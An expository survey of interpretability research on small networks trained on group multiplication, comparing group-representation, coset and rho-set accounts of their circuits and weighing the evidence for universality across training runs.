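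On C₁₁₃, each irrep is a rotation at one of 56 frequencies. One transformer used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. Only frequency 56 appeared in more than one of the four transformers, and no frequency appeared in all four simple networks.

Many of the frequencies in the simple networks are doubles of others in the same network. The clearest case is a C₁₁₈ network that learned frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, followed by 2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56. The last six are the doubles of the first six, since frequency k is the same irrep as 118 − k. For example, doubling 31 gives 62, which is the same irrep as 56. In the four simple networks trained on C₁₁₃, 27 of the 49 listed frequencies are doubles of another frequency in the same network, compared with about 10 expected in random sets of the same sizes.

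A likely reason is that a ReLU distorts a wave of frequency k, adding a component at frequency 2k. The threshold for key representations is so low that these added components could easily meet it. If so, the C₁₁₈ network learned about six frequencies independently instead of twelve, much closer to the transformers' three to five. None of the eight transformers trained on cyclic groups used both a frequency and its double.

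For the other three groups, the irreps are few enough to list in the order in which each network learned them:

| Group | Seed | Simple network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | sign, standard-sign |
| S5 | 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| S5 | 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard |
| S5 | 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |
| S6 | 1 | 5d-b, standard-sign, 5d-a, standard | 5d-b |
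| S6 | 2 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b |
| S6 | 3 | sign, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b, standard | sign, 5d-b |
| S6 | 4 | sign, 5d-b, standard-sign, standard | sign, 5d-b |
| A5 | 1 | standard, 3d-a, 3d-b | 3d-a, 3d-b |
| A5 | 2 | standard, 3d-a, 3d-b | 3d-a, 3d-b |
| A5 | 3 | 3d-a, 5d-a, standard | 5d-a, 3d-b, 3d-a |
| A5 | 4 | 5d-a, 3d-a, standard, 3d-b | standard |

The order in which the networks learn irreps does not follow dimension, since two of the A5 networks learned the five-dimensional irrep before either of the three-dimensional ones. The S5 transformers split evenly between the standard and standard-sign irreps, so the simple networks' preference for standard may not extend to transformers, although four runs are too few to tell.

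### The verdict on universality

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. In their view, all the networks use the GCR algorithm, but which irreps they learn, how many, and in what order vary between runs.

The evidence for the weak version comes from repeating parts of the S5 analysis on all seven groups. In every group, the key representations accounted on average for at least 99% of the simple networks' embeddings and at least 94% of the transformers'. The parts of the hidden layer that depend on ρ(a), ρ(b) or ρ(ab) accounted for between 84% and 96% of its variance. These figures show that the networks' features come from the same list of representations. As with the main S5 network, they do not establish how the neurons compute ρ(ab), so they are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm.

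Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on which algorithm the network is thought to implement. Stander and colleagues found circuits for the cosets of a ten-element subgroup of S5 that used one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the other in the rest. Under GCR these are different circuits, but Stander and colleagues consider them the same because they behave identically.

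Chughtai and colleagues think weak universality is useful even if strong universality fails, because researchers could still build a "periodic table" of the features that networks may learn for a task, like the list of irreps for group multiplication. A single network would contain only some of these features. Their main S5 network, for example, contained two of the six possible irreps, and they had to examine many more networks to find three others. They recommend that researchers check an explanation of one model's behaviour in many other models. For language models, they suggest starting with MultiBERTs, a published set of similar models trained from different seeds.

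### Which differences are only changes of name?

Chughtai and colleagues describe the choice between valid solutions as "somewhat arbitrary". The symmetry of the task guarantees that the choice is arbitrary for some irreps. An automorphism preserves the multiplication table, which is all the network can learn from, so nothing in the task favors either of two irreps that an automorphism exchanges.

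We can relabel any training run with an automorphism φ of the group by replacing every element g with φ(g) in the training pairs and their answers, and moving the initial embedding and unembedding weights for g to φ(g). The answers are still correct because φ preserves the multiplication table. Training updates every element's weights by the same rule, so the relabelled run follows the original step by step. If a neuron in the original network has the weight tr[ρ(g)A] for element g, the corresponding neuron in the relabelled network has the weight tr[ρ(φ⁻¹(g))A]. The relabelled network therefore uses the irrep ρ∘φ⁻¹ where the original uses ρ.

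If the starting weights come from the same distribution for every element, and every training set is equally likely, then the relabelled run is as probable as the original. Networks must therefore learn the two irreps equally often over many runs.

The condition on the training set matters because a particular 40% of the table may happen to favour some irreps. Stander and colleagues drew a new training set for every run, so the argument applies to their networks. A new seed therefore changed both the starting weights and the training pairs. Chughtai and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. They write that the choice varies "even when the training data and architecture are identical", which may mean that the runs shared one training set. If so, the starting weights alone changed the choice, but the irreps may not have been equally likely for that set.

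In C₁₁₃, multiplying every element by any number from 1 to 112 is an automorphism, because 113 is prime. These automorphisms can turn any of the 56 frequencies into any other, so all 56 must be equally likely. The published runs fit this prediction. The four simple networks should use about 35 different frequencies between them on average, given how many each one used, and they use 37. The four transformers should use about 13, and they do.

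Some combinations of frequencies can be more likely than others even if each frequency on its own is equally likely. For example, the simple networks tend to use a frequency together with its double, and relabelling the elements preserves that relation. The 27,720 possible sets of three frequencies fall into 495 classes, and relabelling cannot turn a set in one class into a set in another. The transformer with frequencies 16, 30 and 56 and the one with 11, 12 and 18 belong to different classes, so they differ by more than the names of the elements. This is better evidence against strong universality than the fact that their frequencies differ.

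In C₁₁₈, no automorphism maps an odd frequency to an even one, so symmetry does not require networks to learn the two kinds equally often, even though there are 29 of each. Odd frequencies are faithful, while even ones give elements x and x + 59 the same matrix. The four simple networks used even frequencies 29 times and odd ones 15 times. Doubling would produce such an imbalance, since the double of any frequency is even. The transformers, which show no doubling, used even frequencies 6 times and odd ones 8 times.

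For abelian groups, He and colleagues prove that neurons spread evenly across frequencies, which is more than symmetry requires. Their proof assumes simpler conditions, in which the neurons square their inputs and training covers the whole multiplication table. In their experiment with 1,024 neurons on a group isomorphic to C₁₅, faithful and unfaithful frequencies were about equally common, although no automorphism exchanges them.

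Swapping the labels of two of the five objects gives an automorphism of A5 that exchanges its two three-dimensional irreps, 3d-a and 3d-b, so networks must be equally likely to learn each. In the eight published A5 networks, 3d-a appears seven times and 3d-b six times. The S5 irrep 6d splits into these two irreps when restricted to A5. None of the 50 sampled S5 networks learned 6d, but seven of the eight A5 networks learned at least one of the two.

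**S6** is the only symmetric group with an outer automorphism, a relabelling of its permutations that does not come from renaming the objects. It turns each single swap into a permutation made of three separate swaps. The character of the standard irrep is 3 for a single swap, which leaves four objects in place, and −1 for three separate swaps, which leave none in place. The relabelling therefore turns the standard irrep into one whose character is −1 for a single swap. This must be 5d-a or 5d-b, because the characters of standard and standard-sign for a single swap are 3 and −3. Standard-sign becomes the other of the two.

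The standard irrep of S6 is thus special only when the group is described in the usual way, as permutations of six objects, and the network never receives that description. The simple networks learned standard and 5d-b four times each, standard-sign three times and 5d-a twice. All four transformers learned 5d-b, and none learned standard or standard-sign, one of which is 5d-b's partner under the automorphism. This may be chance, since four transformers that each learned one partner or the other with equal probability would all agree one time in eight. A shared training set could also make agreement more likely.

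The same symmetry applies to subgroups. S6 has exceptional subgroups that have the same structure as S5 but do not fix any of the six objects. Stander and colleagues found circuits for both these and the ordinary S5 subgroups. Over many runs with new training sets, the two kinds of circuit should be equally common.

### The preferences that remain in S5

S5 has no outer automorphism, so no relabelling exchanges any of its irreps. Multiplying by the sign turns standard into standard-sign, but it changes the values of the weights instead of moving them between elements, so the symmetry argument does not apply. The simple networks' preference for standard must therefore come from how they learn this multiplication table. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the size of each irrep's smallest ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute.

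More recent data on S4, the group of permutations of four objects, seem to show the opposite. He and colleagues trained a very wide network on the whole multiplication table of S4 and found that higher-dimensional irreps took a larger share of the neurons. In S5, by contrast, the one-dimensional sign irrep is among the most common, and the six-dimensional irrep never appears.

The results disagree partly because He and colleagues counted neurons, while Chughtai and colleagues counted networks in which an irrep appears. The main S5 network has only 7 sign neurons but 119 standard neurons, so an irrep can appear in almost every network and still occupy few neurons. This difference in counting explains the disagreement about the sign irrep but not the absence of the 6d irrep. The networks of He and colleagues also differ in width, training data and activation function, any of which could affect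 the result.

No general theory yet predicts how often different irreps appear. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) poses the open problem of finding the probability that training selects each set of irreps, for a given group and a network with one hidden layer, as a function of the network's width and the strength of weight decay. Levine says a solution would have to explain the tables of Chughtai and colleagues, which contain only four runs for each group and architecture and leave out the 50 S5 runs. For C₁₁₃, symmetry implies that every frequency is equally likely, but it does not determine how many frequencies a network learns or which ones occur together.

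## Can the same measurements support both accounts?

In the coset account, which Stander and colleagues propose in place of GCR, the hidden layer works with facts such as "ab sends object 1 to place 5". There are 25 possible facts of this kind about a permutation of five objects, and the permutations that satisfy any one of them form a coset of 24 elements. To check the example above, a neuron needs one input that depends on where b sends object 1 and another that depends on which place's object a sends to place 5. If both places are place 3, for instance, ab sends object 1 to place 5. Stander and colleagues found neurons whose two inputs cancel when the places match, so each neuron outputs zero whenever ab lies in its coset. A second neuron with opposite signs responds to mismatches that the first one misses. When either neuron is active, ab lies outside the coset, and the output weights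 lower the logits of the candidates in it.

If the standard irrep's GCR circuit and the coset circuit both worked perfectly, they would assign the same probability to every candidate, even though nothing in the coset circuit's procedure looks like matrix multiplication.

### Counting shared cosets gives the character

Two permutations share one of these 25 cosets whenever they send the same object to the same place. The number of cosets that ab and c share is therefore the number of objects on which they agree, and this satisfies an exact identity:

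number of agreements between ab and c = number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place = 1 + χ(abc⁻¹),

where χ is the standard character. To see why the first two numbers are equal, follow place j through abc⁻¹. First c⁻¹ takes j back to the object that c sends there, and then ab sends that object on. It returns to j only if ab and c send the object to the same place. The last step uses the rule that the standard character is the number of objects left in place, minus one.

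For example, take these two permutations:

| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab sends it to | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| c sends it to | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Agreement | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The permutations ab and c agree on three objects, which they send to places 2, 3 and 5. So abc⁻¹ fixes 2, 3 and 5 and swaps 1 and 4, which gives it a standard character of 3 − 1 = 2. The correct answer agrees with ab on all five objects and has character 4. Every candidate's number of agreements with ab is one more than its character, and adding the same number to all the logits changes neither their ranking nor the probabilities.

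The identity also has a matrix form. For a permutation g, the 5 × 5 matrix P(g) that shuffles coordinates has a 1 in row j and column i if g sends i to j, and a 0 otherwise, so its 25 entries are the 25 coset facts. The number of cosets that ab and c share is tr[P(ab)P(c⁻¹)], which is the third step of GCR applied to P instead of the standard irrep.

Trained neurons have less uniform outputs. One neuron that Stander and colleagues use as an illustration outputs zero when ab is in its coset, but anything from 0 to 8 when it is not, so a circuit built from such neurons would match the character only approximately.

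### Which irreps can a coset function contain?

Stander and colleagues prove that any function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup H can have a nonzero component in the irrep ρ only if some nonzero vector stays unchanged under every matrix ρ(h) with h in H.

The proof starts with the function that equals 1 on H and 0 elsewhere. Up to a constant factor, its coefficient matrix for ρ is the average of the matrices ρ(h) for h in H. This average projects any vector onto the vectors that H leaves unchanged, so it is zero if H fixes only the zero vector. Moving from H to another of its cosets multiplies the coefficient by an invertible matrix, so a zero coefficient stays zero. Every function that is constant on the cosets is a weighted sum of these functions, so the result holds for all of them.

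For S5, the lemma gives the following irreps for the larger subgroups. The trivial irrep can always appear as well.

| Subgroup | Elements | Cosets | Nontrivial irreps that can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, the even permutations | 60 | 2 | sign |
| S4, fixing one object | 24 | 5 | standard |
| F20, the maps x → mx + k modulo 5 with m ≠ 0 | 20 | 6 | one of the 5d irreps |
| A4, the even permutations fixing one object | 12 | 10 | sign, standard, standard-sign |
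| S3 × S2, keeping three objects apart from the other two | 12 | 10 | standard, the other 5d irrep |
| D10, the symmetries of a pentagon | 10 | 12 | sign, 5d-a, 5d-b |

In each row, the dimensions of the irreps, including 1 for the trivial irrep, add up to the number of cosets. S5 has 17 subgroups up to conjugacy, not counting S5 itself and the trivial subgroup. Of these, only the first three in the table give a single nontrivial irrep.

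The counting identity extends to all of these subgroups, so counting cosets always produces a sum of characters. For example, every permutation shuffles the six cosets of F20, and the number of cosets that ab and c send to the same place is 1 plus the character of the 5d irrep in that row, evaluated at abc⁻¹. For D10, the count is 1 plus three characters.

### The evidence for GCR, reconsidered

Chughtai and colleagues based their case on the logits, the embeddings, the hidden neurons and ablations. Stander and colleagues argue that most of this evidence fits a coset-based account equally well, and say they could not replicate the rest.

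GCR and coset counting both predict that the logits are sums of characters. Stander and colleagues found that the logits correlate with an irrep's character whenever that irrep appears in the weights, which is consistent with both accounts. The imperfect fit does not help to decide between them either, because approximate matrix multiplication or coset neurons with uneven outputs could cause it.

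The embeddings also fit both accounts. In the main S5 network, they lie mostly in the 16 dimensions of the standard irrep, which GCR treats as the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. The 25 coset facts span the same 16 dimensions, plus one for the constant function, so a network that stored where each permutation sends each object would produce the same measurement. Stander and colleagues confirmed that the weights concentrate on particular irreps, but they found no look-up table of representation matrices except for the sign irrep. Part of this disagreement is about coordinates, because a linear change of coordinates turns the coset facts into the standard irrep's matrix entries.

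In the original paper, Chughtai and colleagues plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The permutations clustered into cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but the subgroup changed from run to run. Because t-SNE is partly random, the researchers found it hard to tell whether the clusters were meaningful.

The matrices ρ(ab) could be recovered from the hidden layer of a network that had never multiplied matrices, so recovering them is not direct evidence of matrix multiplication. For example, 25 perfect coset detectors would supply every entry of the shuffling matrix P(ab), and removing its fixed direction would leave the standard matrix ρ(ab). The output weights would also match the trace formula, since counting shared cosets is a trace. Stander and colleagues found the multiplication itself only for the sign irrep.

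Ablations do not distinguish between the two accounts either. Whether ab sends object 1 to place 5 is a function of ab, and apart from a constant, that function lies in the standard part. Removing the standard ρ(ab) part of the hidden layer would therefore disable a coset circuit too. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all of these ablations. They removed the neurons whose weights did not follow cosets, and 126 of their 128 S5 networks lost no accuracy.

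### What GCR leaves unexplained

Stander and colleagues also present evidence that they think only the coset account explains. The most direct is coset concentration, the property of a neuron whose weights are constant, or nearly so, on each coset of some nontrivial subgroup. A neuron that uses the standard irrep has weights of the form tr[ρ(g)A], and GCR doesn't specify the matrix A. Almost any A would give all 120 permutations different weights, but the neurons for the subgroups H₁ to H₅ have about five different weights for a and five for b. GCR allows such weights but doesn't predict them. Across 128 S5 networks and 100 S6 networks, over 99.2% of neurons concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup to at least some degree, most almost perfectly.

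The output weights show a similar pattern. Stander and colleagues compared the lists of output weights for pairs of neurons:

| Pair of neurons | Mean correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| same coset | 0.814 | 0.445 |
| same conjugacy class of subgroups only | −0.002 | 0.222 |
| baseline | −0.003 | 0.163 |

Neurons in the same conjugacy class often use the same irrep, so Stander and colleagues conclude that the network treats a coset, but not an irrep, as a unit. The value of 0.814 supports their conclusion, because GCR gives no reason to expect output weights to group by coset. The value near zero is weaker evidence, because it is also compatible with GCR. The standard irrep has 16 independent directions for a neuron's output weights, and two randomly chosen directions are uncorrelated on average.

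Another argument is based on the numbers of subgroups and irreps. S5 has 156 subgroups but only 7 irreps, S6 has 1,455 subgroups and 11 irreps, and S12 has over 10 billion subgroups and 77 irreps. As n grows, the number of subgroups of Sₙ increases at least exponentially in n², while the number of irreps increases roughly exponentially in √n. Subgroups and irreps therefore cannot be matched one to one, and Stander and colleagues conclude from this that the two algorithms are not equivalent. Counting every subgroup separately overstates the gap, because conjugate subgroups allow the same irreps, and the 156 subgroups of S5 form only 19 conjugacy classes. The mismatch also does not show which of the two descriptions a trained network follows.

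Stander and colleagues also point to their circuits for the cosets of D10, which they say behave identically despite using different 5d irreps in different runs. The characters of the two irreps suggest that the circuits behave differently. D10 is a subgroup of F20, and in each 5d irrep it leaves exactly one direction unchanged. In one of the irreps, all of F20 leaves that direction unchanged too. A neuron that lies entirely in this irrep and is constant on D10's cosets must therefore also be constant on the larger cosets of F20, so it can distinguish only those 6 cosets. In the other irrep, the ten elements of F20 outside D10 reverse the direction, so the two D10 cosets inside each F20 coset get opposite weights, and a neuron can distinguish all 12 D10 cosets. If the neurons are as pure as Stander and colleagues report, GCR is right to treat the circuits as different.

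### Why does each neuron use a single irrep?

Wu and colleagues raise the reverse objection, that cosets do not explain irrep sparsity. The lemma limits which irreps a coset function can contain, but usually allows several. If a neuron's weights were an arbitrary function on the 12 cosets of D10, the expected shares would be 5/12 for each 5d irrep and 1/12 each for the sign and trivial irreps. Instead, each trained neuron uses only one irrep.

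A function on the five cosets of H₅ generally has a constant part and a standard part, but the simplest trained coset neurons have no constant part, because their five weights add up to zero. In the illustrative neuron of Stander and colleagues, for example, the weights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Adding 1 to all of this neuron's weights for a and subtracting 1 from all of its weights for b would leave its output unchanged, so the coset account allows either version.

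Weight decay could explain the missing constant, since the extra amounts make the weights larger without changing what the neuron does. It less clearly explains why a D10 neuron uses one of the two 5d irreps rather than both. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why their circuits always end up using one irrep. They suggest that training may favour solutions in which the correct answer scores well above the others, and they doubt that the irrep is connected to what the circuit does.

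Irrep sparsity fits GCR more easily, because GCR has a separate circuit for each irrep, but GCR does not explain coset concentration. Neither property implies the other. The standard character is irrep-sparse, but it reaches 4 only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. The function that equals 1 on H₅ and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but mixes the trivial and standard irreps. Wu and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined, so they looked for a structure that would produce both.

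### Disagreement about the function and about the steps

The two accounts describe largely the same function, in which the logit of c is approximately a sum of characters of abc⁻¹, but they differ on how the network computes it. For the standard irrep, GCR requires the hidden layer to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b and add up the products, while the coset account only requires it to check whether two places match.

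Most of the evidence for GCR concerns the function the network computes or the information available in its hidden layer. This evidence includes the correlations with characters, the shares of variance, the recovered matrices and the ablations of whole irreps. Finding out which steps the network takes requires examining individual neurons, and there the evidence favors the coset account. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues has 119 standard neurons. The coset account needs only 50, two for each of the 25 cosets, while the multiplication schemes that Chughtai and colleagues suggest would need at least 196.

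For the sign irrep, the two accounts describe the same steps. The neurons that multiply the signs of a and b also determine whether ab lies in A5 or in its other coset, so both descriptions are correct.

A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish the two accounts experimentally. *How a network learns a finite group*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on transformers trained on two groups of 104 elements, one dihedral and one dicyclic. The groups have identical character tables, but the dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order 2 and the dicyclic group has only one.

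The experiment used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify from a network's internal activity which coset of each normal subgroup contained the product. Across 105 matched pairs of runs, the probe did no better on average than a reference built only from the irreps on which the network concentrated. The post concludes that cosets add nothing to the irreps.

Coset circuits would also produce that result, so it is not evidence against them. By the lemma, coset functions are made of parts that belong to irreps, so information about cosets need not appear outside those parts. The test also covered only normal subgroups, while the disputed circuits in S5 use non-normal subgroups.

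The experiment also measured how much more of the variance in the logits is explained by full representation matrices than by characters alone. The difference averaged 0.063 for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group. The post's author had predicted the opposite order, could not explain the result, and does not consider the disagreement between the two accounts settled.

Two of the original authors, Chughtai and Nanda, knew of the criticism before it appeared. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence. Both accounts remain in use. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) starts from GCR, including the step in which the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Marchetti and colleagues describe the coset construction as an alternative to the one based on irreps, and credit Wu and colleagues with unifying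 the two.

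## What structure did both accounts miss?

In their trained networks, Wu and colleagues found small sets of vectors that an irrep's matrices permute. They call such a set a ρ-set. Weights built from a ρ-set belong to one irrep and are constant on cosets, the two properties that the earlier accounts had noticed separately. The ρ-set also determines how the neurons combine, which neither account had fully worked out.

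### An example of a ρ-set

The standard irrep of S5 comes from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices, which permute the five coordinate vectors (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Subtracting 1/5 from every coordinate removes each vector's component along the fixed direction and leaves five vectors v₁ to v₅ in the four-dimensional space of the irrep. The first is (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5). If g sends object j to place i, then ρ(g) sends vⱼ to vᵢ, so the five vectors form a ρ-set. They lie on a sphere, with an angle of about 104° between any two.

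Wu and colleagues plotted two three-dimensional ρ-sets that they had read directly from trained weights. In a network trained on S4, the vectors were the four corners of a regular tetrahedron, and in one trained on A5 they were the twelve corners of an icosahedron.

Applying all of an irrep's matrices to any starting vector gives a ρ-set, but usually a large one. The set is small if many group elements leave the starting vector unchanged. These elements form a subgroup called the vector's stabiliser, and the number of vectors in the set is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser. The stabiliser of v₅ is H₅, the 24 permutations that fix object 5, so its ρ-set has 120/24 = 5 vectors.

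### Finding ρ-sets in the weights

An irrep-sparse neuron has weights tr[ρ(a)A], tr[ρ(b)B] and tr[ρ(c)C] for a, b and c. Wu and colleagues estimated the matrices A, B and C for every neuron and looked for patterns in them.

They first found that C is approximately a positive multiple of BA. Each matrix also has rank one, meaning it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. A and B share one of these vectors, u, which is approximately the same for all the neurons that use the irrep. The other vectors differ between neurons but cluster tightly around a few points, which form a ρ-set. Some irreps have more than one such set in the same network.

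Up to scale, each neuron therefore has two vectors v and v′ from the ρ-set, and its weights are

- vᵀρ(a)u for the first input,
- −uᵀρ(b)v′ for the second input,
- −vᵀρ(c)v′ for the candidate c,

where xᵀy is the dot product of x and y. There is a neuron for every pair (v, v′), or several neurons whose combined strength is the same for every pair.

He and colleagues prove that training produces part of this pattern in neurons that square their inputs. Each neuron settles on one irrep, its coefficient matrices have rank one, and the three matrices align as Wu and colleagues observed. The theorem does not explain why different neurons share the same u or why their other vectors form a finite set.

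### The ρ-set circuit

Adding up the neurons gives the circuit's contribution to the logit of c:

−Σ vᵀρ(c)v′ · ReLU[vᵀρ(a)u − uᵀρ(b)v′],

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors in the ρ-set. For the standard irrep there are 25 pairs. Write u as five numbers u₁ to u₅ that add up to zero, one for each object. The neuron for the pair (vᵢ, vⱼ) then looks up two of these numbers. Its first input is uₖ, where k is the object that a sends to place i. Its second is −uₘ, where m is the place to which b sends object j. The two cancel when k = m, and in that case ab sends object j to place i.

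This is a coset neuron of the kind that Stander and colleagues described, and its five different weights come from u. The circuit also specifies output weights of −4/5 for the 24 candidates that send j to i and 1/5 for the other 96. The coset account required only that the output weights be lower inside the coset than outside it.

The coset account needed two neurons for each coset because one ReLU misses half of the mismatches, but the ρ-set circuit needs only one. ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x terms cancel across the 25 neurons because v₁ to v₅ add up to zero. The circuit therefore behaves as if every neuron computed half the absolute value of its input.

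### The logits depend on one group element

A change of variables simplifies the formula. Choose coordinates in which the irrep's matrices preserve lengths and angles, and let w = ρ(a⁻¹)v and w′ = ρ(b)v′. The matrices only permute the ρ-set, so as v and v′ run over all pairs of its vectors, w and w′ do too. The logit becomes

−Σ wᵀρ(g)w′ · ReLU[uᵀ(w − w′)], with g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

The inputs and the candidate now appear only through g, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call this bi-equivariance, meaning equivariance in both inputs. Multiplying a and c on the left by the same element, or b and c on the right, does not change the logit. The network's design does not enforce this symmetry. Bi-equivariance implies that the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which Wu and colleagues use to derive guarantees of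 a network's accuracy.

GCR has the same property, because χ(abc⁻¹) equals χ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹) for a real irrep. But the coset account does not guarantee it, since the weights of different coset neurons could be unrelated.

### Why the correct answer gets the highest logit

For the standard irrep, vᵢᵀρ(g)vⱼ is 4/5 if g sends j to i and −1/5 otherwise. Substituting these values gives

logit = K − Σ ReLU(u_g(j) − uⱼ),

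where the sum runs over the five objects j, u_g(j) is the number at the place to which g sends j, and K is the same for every candidate.

The sum is never negative, and it is zero when g is the identity, so no candidate can beat the correct answer. Another candidate ties only if its sum is also zero, which means that no object moves to a place with a larger number. Because g only rearranges the five numbers, the increases and decreases must balance, so no object moves to a place with a smaller number either. If u₁ to u₅ are all different, every object must stay where it is, and g is the identity. If two of them were equal, say u₁ and u₂, swapping objects 1 and 2 would keep the sum at zero, and a wrong answer would tie with the correct one.

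If u holds Stander and colleagues' illustrative weights, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then K is 8, so the correct answer has a logit of 8. If g swaps objects 1 and 2, the sum is 2 and the logit is 6. If g swaps objects 1 and 5, the logit is 0. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer is always the smallest gap between two of the five numbers. For a vector u of fixed length, this gap is largest when the numbers are evenly spaced.

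Wu and colleagues' proof that the correct answer scores highest covers only some irreps, including the standard irrep and one of the 5d irreps of S5. For the others, they offer a heuristic argument based on the ReLU being zero when w = w′, which is also when wᵀw′ is largest.

The result in fact holds for any ρ-set in any nontrivial real irrep. Order the vectors of the set by their dot products with u, from largest to smallest. Let sₖ be the sum of the first k vectors, and let δₖ be the gap between the k-th dot product and the next. Since the vectors of the whole set add up to zero, the logit can be rewritten as

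Σ δₖ · sₖᵀρ(g)sₖ.

The matrix ρ(g) does not change the length of sₖ, so each term is largest when ρ(g) leaves sₖ unchanged. The identity therefore maximizes every term. If the irrep is faithful and the dot products are all different, no other element does.

### The logits are not characters

Under GCR, all ten candidates that differ from the correct answer by one swap get the same score, because the character depends only on a permutation's cycle type. The ρ-set circuit scores them differently depending on which objects are swapped. Characters should therefore explain only part of the logits, even in a network that implements the circuit perfectly.

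For the five-vector circuit with evenly spaced numbers in u, the standard character explains 52.6% of the variance in the logits. Other choices of u give between 25% and 57%. Two of the transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained allow a direct comparison, because each used a single irrep:

| Transformer | Irrep | Share explained by the character | ρ-set circuit, evenly spaced u | GCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
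| A5, seed 4 | standard | 52.8% | 52.6% | 100% |
| S6, seed 1 | 5d-b | 44.5% | 44.3% | 100% |

The second prediction assumes that 5d-b is the irrep that the outer automorphism of S6 exchanges with standard, which would give it a ρ-set of six vectors. The agreement suggests that the variance characters leave unexplained comes from the algorithm itself. Chughtai and colleagues had attributed it to inexact matrix multiplication. Coset neurons with the same weights would give the same figures, so the comparison is evidence against exact GCR but not against the coset account.

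Their main S5 network doesn't fit a single circuit of this kind. The standard character explains 59% of the variance in its logits, the sign character explains 26%, and 15% is unexplained. Even if all the unexplained variance belonged to the standard irrep, the standard character would account for 79% of the standard part, well above the maximum of 57% for a single circuit. The network's 119 standard neurons could form several circuits with different vectors u, and the sum of these circuits could be closer to a character.

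### How the three properties are related

Wu and colleagues call a function on the group a projected ρ-set if it has the form uᵀρ(g)v, where v belongs to a ρ-set and at least one group element other than the identity leaves v unchanged. Each of a neuron's two lists of input weights has this form (or its mirror image, with v on the left).

Such a function is irrep-sparse, because uᵀρ(g)v equals tr[ρ(g)A] with A = vuᵀ. It is also coset-concentrated. If h is in the stabiliser of v, then ρ(gh)v = ρ(g)v, so the function is constant on each left coset of the stabiliser. The mirror-image form is constant on right cosets. Within one ρ-set, the stabilisers of different vectors are conjugate, which explains why a neuron's two lists of weights follow the cosets of conjugate subgroups.

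Wu and colleagues state that a function with both properties is a projected ρ-set, though neither property is enough alone. Their proof works if the irrep appears only once in the permutation representation on the subgroup's cosets, or equivalently if the subgroup leaves only one direction unchanged. This is true of every S5 subgroup with eight or more elements for which the irrep appears at all.

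It can fail for smaller subgroups. For example, the six permutations in S5 that fix both object 4 and object 5 also fix v₄ and v₅ in the standard irrep, and therefore every linear combination of the two. A function on S5 can add a score that depends on where g sends object 4 to a different score that depends on where g sends object 5. If each set of five scores sums to zero, the function lies in the standard irrep and is constant on the subgroup's cosets. But its matrix A generally has rank two, in which case the function is a sum of two projected ρ-sets and cannot be written as one.

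The two earlier observations therefore don't quite imply the new one, so the rank-one pattern that Wu and colleagues measured adds information. But most of what their account adds concerns how neurons combine. Knowing that each neuron is irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated would not tell us that the neurons share the same u, cover every pair of vectors with equal strength, or have output weights determined by their input weights.

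### Does ρ-set size explain which irreps networks learn?

The 50 S5 networks learned standard more often than standard-sign, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the number of neurons each circuit needs. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign turns some of the vectors v₁ to v₅ into their negatives, so the smallest ρ-set for standard-sign contains ten vectors, v₁ to v₅ and −v₁ to −v₅. A complete circuit then needs at least 100 neurons, four times as many as for standard.

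| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Pairs of vectors | Frequency in the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 2 | 4 | among the two most common |
| standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | among the two most common |
| one 5d irrep | 5 | 6 | 36 | less common |
| standard-sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | less common |
| the other 5d irrep | 5 | 10 | 100 | less common |
| 6d | 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

Wu and colleagues report that ordering the irreps by ρ-set size matches the order of their frequencies. They print a ρ-set size of 12 for the second 5d irrep, but the 12-element stabiliser they list for it gives 120/12 = 10.

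The match is weaker evidence than it appears. Wu and colleagues compared ρ-set sizes with previously published frequencies for one group with six nontrivial irreps. Dimension gives nearly the same order, and ρ-set size improves on it mainly by separating standard from standard-sign. But ρ-set size also wrongly separates the two 5d irreps. A circuit for one of them needs 36 neurons, closer to standard's 25 than to the other's 100, yet Chughtai and colleagues found both about as often as standard-sign.

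The networks trained on A5 are a test on a second group, and there the order is wrong:

| A5 irrep | Smallest ρ-set | Pairs of vectors | Simple networks (of 4) | Transformers (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 5 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5d-a | 6 | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| 3d-a | 12 | 144 | 4 | 3 |
| 3d-b | 12 | 144 | 3 | 3 |

The three-dimensional irreps have the largest ρ-sets but appear most often overall. The simple networks have only 128 neurons, too few for even one complete circuit with 144 pairs. These networks must use the irreps in some other way, so the size of a complete circuit cannot determine whether they learn them.

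S6 fits the explanation better. Standard and its partner under the outer automorphism have ρ-sets of six vectors, while standard-sign and its partner have sets of twelve. If 5d-b is the partner of standard, the networks most often learned the two irreps with the smaller sets. This is only mild support because there were so few runs.

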